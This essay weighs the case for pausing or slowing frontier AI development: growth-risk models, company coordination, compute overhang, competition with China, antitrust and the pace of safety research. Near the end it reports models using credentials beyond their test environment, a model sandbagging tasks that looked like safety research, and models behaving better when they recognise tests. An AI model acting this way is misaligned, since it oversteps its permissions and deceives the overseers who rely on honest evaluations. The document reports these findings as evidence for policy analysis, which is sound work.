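*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies this idea to technology as a whole. In its simplest model, the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. If the hazard never falls towards zero, a catastrophe will eventually happen however fast technology advances. If it does fall, faster progress shortens the time spent at each dangerous level and makes long-term survival more likely. Stopping for good is the worst choice because it holds the hazard constant, and any constant hazard above zero eventually leads to catastrophe.

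Their second reason is that richer people will pay more for safety. As people consume more, each extra dollar of consumption is worth less to them, and they have more to lose by dying. The hazard may therefore rise at first and then fall as societies adopt stricter rules. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises total risk is usually positive and may well be high.

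This is weaker support for scaling up AI than it seems. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their result is not an argument against regulating risky technologies, since faster growth helps partly by bringing strict regulation sooner. With step risk, faster growth may make no difference or do harm. The basic result also assumes that all the technologies affecting the risk speed up together, whereas larger training runs push AI ahead of the laws and institutions that might control it.

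They give an example in which this imbalance makes catastrophe certain. Safety measures improve at a rate that doesn't depend on technology and multiply the hazard by (1 + t)^−2, where t is time, while better technology raises it. If technology grows as (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard adds up to 2 over all time, and the chance of survival is e^−2, or about 14%. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, the total hazard grows without limit and the chance of survival is zero.

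So for AI, the answer depends largely on whether safety work needs more capable models or more time. Researchers may need capable models to study or to do some of the work, but laws, secure computer systems and trustworthy tests take time to build. In 2026, the leading companies had to interrupt training to improve their security after their models had caused harm.

### Would companies slow down together?

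A company that slows down alone may lose customers without slowing the frontier much. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two companies would slow down together without a government forcing them to. In their model, each company can develop at any speed from zero to a maximum, while safety advances at a fixed rate below that maximum. Whenever the more capable company is ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

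The outcome depends on how fast a company's own progress raises its profits (α), how fast its rival's progress lowers them (β), and how fast safety advances as a fraction of full development speed (g). The example in the last column uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, with a constant hazard whenever the leader is ahead of safety.

| Outcome | Condition on the hazard | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race, and lasting joint restraint is impossible | Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 |
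| Either racing or restraint can last | Between the two limits | 0.5 to 1 |
| Restraint can last, and all-out racing cannot | Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 |

If safety advanced at 80% of full speed instead of 50%, the two limits would fall to 0.2 and 0.4. Faster safety research therefore makes restraint easier to sustain, because companies give up less by waiting for it.

Between the limits, both companies would be better off if both paced themselves, but neither can bring this about alone, because the other may keep racing. Secrecy makes the problem worse. If a company can hide its internal models for six months and safety advances at half speed, it can build a lead equal to three months of full-speed work before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see value in outside evaluators, such as METR, who follow what a company develops internally.

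The model is too simple to use for judging which case applies to today's developers. It assumes that both companies know the hazard, although real executives disagree about it, and that neither company can speed up safety by investing in it. The companies in the model also count a disaster only as lost profit. A company that thinks this way may race at a level of risk that nearly everyone else would reject, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to companies alone.

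### Would a pause end in a sudden jump?

Most of the current objections to a slowdown came up in a 2023 debate hosted by Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism. According to *Pause For Thought*, everyone involved thought AI was dangerous, but the organisers could find nobody to argue for the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute had requested. One worry was an overhang, a build-up of unused compute, methods or capability that allows a sudden jump when a limit ends. Chips would keep improving during the pause, and companies would then use them all at once, losing the chance to find problems in a series of slightly stronger models. *AI pause will likely backfire* also warned of such a jump.

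If training compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year, it could jump 2.2-fold after a six-month pause and 25-fold after a two-year pause. If researchers kept improving training methods sixfold a year during the two-year pause but could not use them in large runs, the better methods would multiply the effect of that jump by a further 36.

Such a jump would take companies roughly to where they would have been without the pause. People would lose the gradual approach to that point and would have to weigh this loss against what they learned during the pause. A government could prevent the jump by lifting the limit in stages. Gan's safest policy does this by returning the company to its original pace, even though the company has enough compute to go much faster.

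Gan finds that a jump can even reduce risk. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points, even if safety research achieves nothing, because the company resumes with more compute and spends less time at the most dangerous levels. But this assumes that a given advance carries the same step risk at any speed, which people who worry about overhang deny. If a sudden advance is much more dangerous than a gradual one, catching up could cancel the benefit of the pause.

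### Would China take the lead?

The objection in 2023 was that if the United States paused and China did not, China would catch up and Americans would gain nothing. Politicians now make the point more forcefully. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation", according to Lawfare. President Trump wrote that "the only one that is happy about it is China", according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger*.

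A short slowdown would use up only part of the lead. The AI Futures Project puts America's lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the best American models stopped improving. Lifland and colleagues point out that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese companies, which would have weaker models to distil and less advanced methods to steal. Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by acting against chip smuggling and distillation, which would leave more time to spend on safety.

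Whether using a lead to slow down reduces the risk depends on who would develop advanced AI first and how they would behave. Suppose an American company would run a 20% risk of catastrophe at full speed and 10% after a delay, while a Chinese company would run a 50% risk. If the delay raised the Chinese company's chance of being first from 5% to 25%, the overall risk would fall from 21.5% to 20%. If it raised that chance to 30%, the overall risk would rise to 22%. The 50% figure is illustrative. Many people who worry about China are thinking of its political system rather than its safety practices, and a permanent worldwide dictatorship could itself count as an existential catastrophe.

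*Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that Chinese leaders can accept models one or two years behind America's because they expect to win by putting AI into robots, drones and weapons. If so, they might rush to build superintelligence if America did, but might not if America slowed down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing sacrifices safety for speed and makes a rival more likely to race too. It rejects the common view that racing is each country's best choice whatever the other does. Its argument is plausible but hard to test before one side changes course.

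A slowdown much longer than the lead would need China's agreement. Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, has proposed a negotiated freeze on training and releasing new models. Dario Amodei says any agreement must either have "ironclad verifiability" or be limited enough that cheating would not be a military disaster. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using existing talks with China to prepare ways of checking compliance.

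The American plan for pacing could make such an agreement harder to reach. Amodei's September essay also called for slowing China down and widening the gap. *China Daily* compared the proposal to a club that wrote its rules before announcing the guest list, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

### Who gains when the leaders slow down?

If only careful companies slow down, careless ones could take the lead. *Pause For Thought* notes that the companies most likely to obey a poorly enforced pause are those that care most about safety. *AI pause will likely backfire* predicts that AI work would move to places with laxer rules.

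Some experimental evidence suggests that competition encourages carelessness. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe development and a faster, unsafe kind. They were more inclined to choose the unsafe kind when they were behind, and their choices also depended on what their opponent had just done. People playing a simple game have far less at stake than an AI company, but the result supports the idea that slowing down alone is not enough. Binding rules for every large developer would address most of this problem within one country, but would do less about developers abroad.

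Smaller companies have the opposite fear, that they will never catch up. In the NPR story that WKAR republished, David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models said that after an industry-wide freeze, whoever had the strongest model would dominate the market. He estimates that his institute is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, warned that smaller rivals might have to sell themselves to the leaders or close.

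A government can reduce one of these worries by accepting more of the other. If everyone has to stop, the leaders keep their advantage. If the rules only cap capability, followers can continue until they reach the cap, which helps smaller companies but also lets careless ones catch up.

More competition may also mean more danger. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. According to the summary in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), when the same resources are spread over more companies, more of them go towards speed. Concentrated power is a serious drawback of a slowdown, but breaking up the industry would not necessarily make it safer.

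American antitrust law makes it risky for companies to agree to slow down. In April, Omeed Assefi, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that AI companies must not break the rules on sharing information and collaborating, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). In June, Felstead warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that antitrust law might prevent a coordinated pause.

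On 18 September, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They say the companies illegally agreed to slow down when, on 12 September, Amodei published his essay and the leaders of the other three supported it. They claim this will make AI subscriptions worth less. Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the subscribers do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down.

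Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" to let companies discuss safety, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Sam Altman replied that companies could begin without waiting for an exemption. A law that set the pace would avoid most of the legal problem, because companies would be obeying a rule instead of making a deal with competitors. It would also give smaller companies and the public a say in the rule.

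### Could a temporary limit become permanent?

Some participants in the 2023 debate wanted a pause to last until the government had set up an AI regulator. *Pause For Thought* warns that regulators tend to err on the side of preventing things, including good ones. Its examples are American nuclear power, where very few new plants were built for decades, and medicines that reach patients years late. If AI regulators behaved the same way, a pause meant to last months could end most progress.

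Some past restrictions on research were temporary, and others have lasted. Biologists agreed in 1974 to stop some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and resumed them within a few years under new safety guidelines. Bans on human cloning have lasted for decades. AI rules in the United States have so far been fragile, since President Trump revoked his predecessor's reporting requirements after little more than a year.

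A permanent limit might not prevent catastrophe. If the world froze AI at a level that carried a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, the chance of catastrophe within a thousand years would be 63%. To keep the long-run risk low, the limit would have to hold AI at a level where the yearly risk was close to zero, or people would have to keep making existing AI safer.

Lawmakers could reduce the risk that a limit becomes permanent by having it expire on a fixed date unless they vote to renew it. But the limit could then expire before safety research has succeeded. Ending the limit when researchers achieve a specified result avoids this problem, if people can agree on whether they have achieved it.

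### How fast does safety research reduce the risk?

In Gan's model, a short delay is worthwhile if each month of safety research removes more later hazard than a month of standing still adds. This assumes that development later continues at the pace it would have had without the delay. At the start of the scenario, the total hazard still to come is 1.39 and standing still adds 0.0024 a month, so a month of research needs to remove only 0.17% of later hazard, about a fiftieth of the rate Gan assumes. By month 16, even the assumed rate is too low to justify a delay, because the current AI model is already very dangerous and most of the danger that research could have prevented has passed.

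That favours an early pause. Some people in the 2023 debate instead proposed a "surgical pause" just before AI became dangerous, when researchers would have better models to study. Bostrom's advice to hurry and then pause relies on the same idea. Gan tests it by supposing that safety research becomes three times as productive during the period and that half of what researchers learn early on becomes useless. The best time for a year-long pause then moves from the start to month 9, but waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 30% to 27%. It is safer to err on the early side, because pausing too late can do harm in this example, whereas pausing too early has little downside.

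No one has measured m, but researchers can measure how often models misbehave in tests, and some of those rates have fallen quickly. Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 used files and credentials from outside the test environment about one-thirteenth as often as Mythos 5 did, a drop of more than three and a half halvings. If all dangerous behaviour became rarer at that rate, a slowdown would be very worthwhile. But GPT-6 Astra did better than its predecessor on one test of overstepping and worse on another. Models also recognise tests more often than they used to, so a lower rate may partly reflect models behaving better when they know they are being tested.

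Safety knowledge must also carry over to stronger models. Gan's main results assume that all of it does. If half were lost as capability rose, keeping the promised cap after a year of safety research would require that research to be more productive than the AI Futures Project's judgements imply. New models also bring new problems. For example, GPT-6 Astra quietly did worse work when a task looked like safety research, which its predecessor essentially did not.

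That problem matters for the hope that AI will do much of the safety research itself. Amodei argues that today's models already make this research far more productive than it was a few years ago. The claim is plausible, because AI is clearly speeding up other research at Anthropic. But GPT-6 Astra's useful output fell by more than a third on OpenAI's matched tasks, and a loss of that size could cancel much of the gain.

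AI is also better at work that people can check easily. An AI can try thousands of ways to make a model cheat less on a given test and use the scores to see which ones worked, but no score can yet show whether a method will still control a model much more intelligent than its developers. A misaligned model might also pass on its own goals to the model it helps train. Lifland and colleagues suggest allowing companies to do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier, which would delay when AI could do this. If the rule covered safety research, safety researchers couldn't use the best models either.

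More compute may help safety research less than it seems. Gan assumes that devoting 20 times as large a share of compute to safety makes researchers learn only 2.7 times as fast, because they also need ideas and gain some knowledge from watching models in use. *AI pause will likely backfire* warned that alignment research would stall during a pause, and that plausible but false theories would become accepted because nobody could test them. That objection is weaker now than in 2023, because researchers have models that hack, cheat and recognise tests, and could study these for a long time without training larger ones.

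Developers could learn more about m by giving similar safety teams different amounts of time and compute, then testing their methods on problems the teams had not seen and on the next, stronger model. Better evidence would also reduce how much customers lose in a slowdown. In Gan's scenario, a regulator who has to allow for research being only 69% as productive as assumed must impose a policy that makes customers lose 13% of five years' services. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the assumed rate, it could keep the same promises with a loss of 4.1%.
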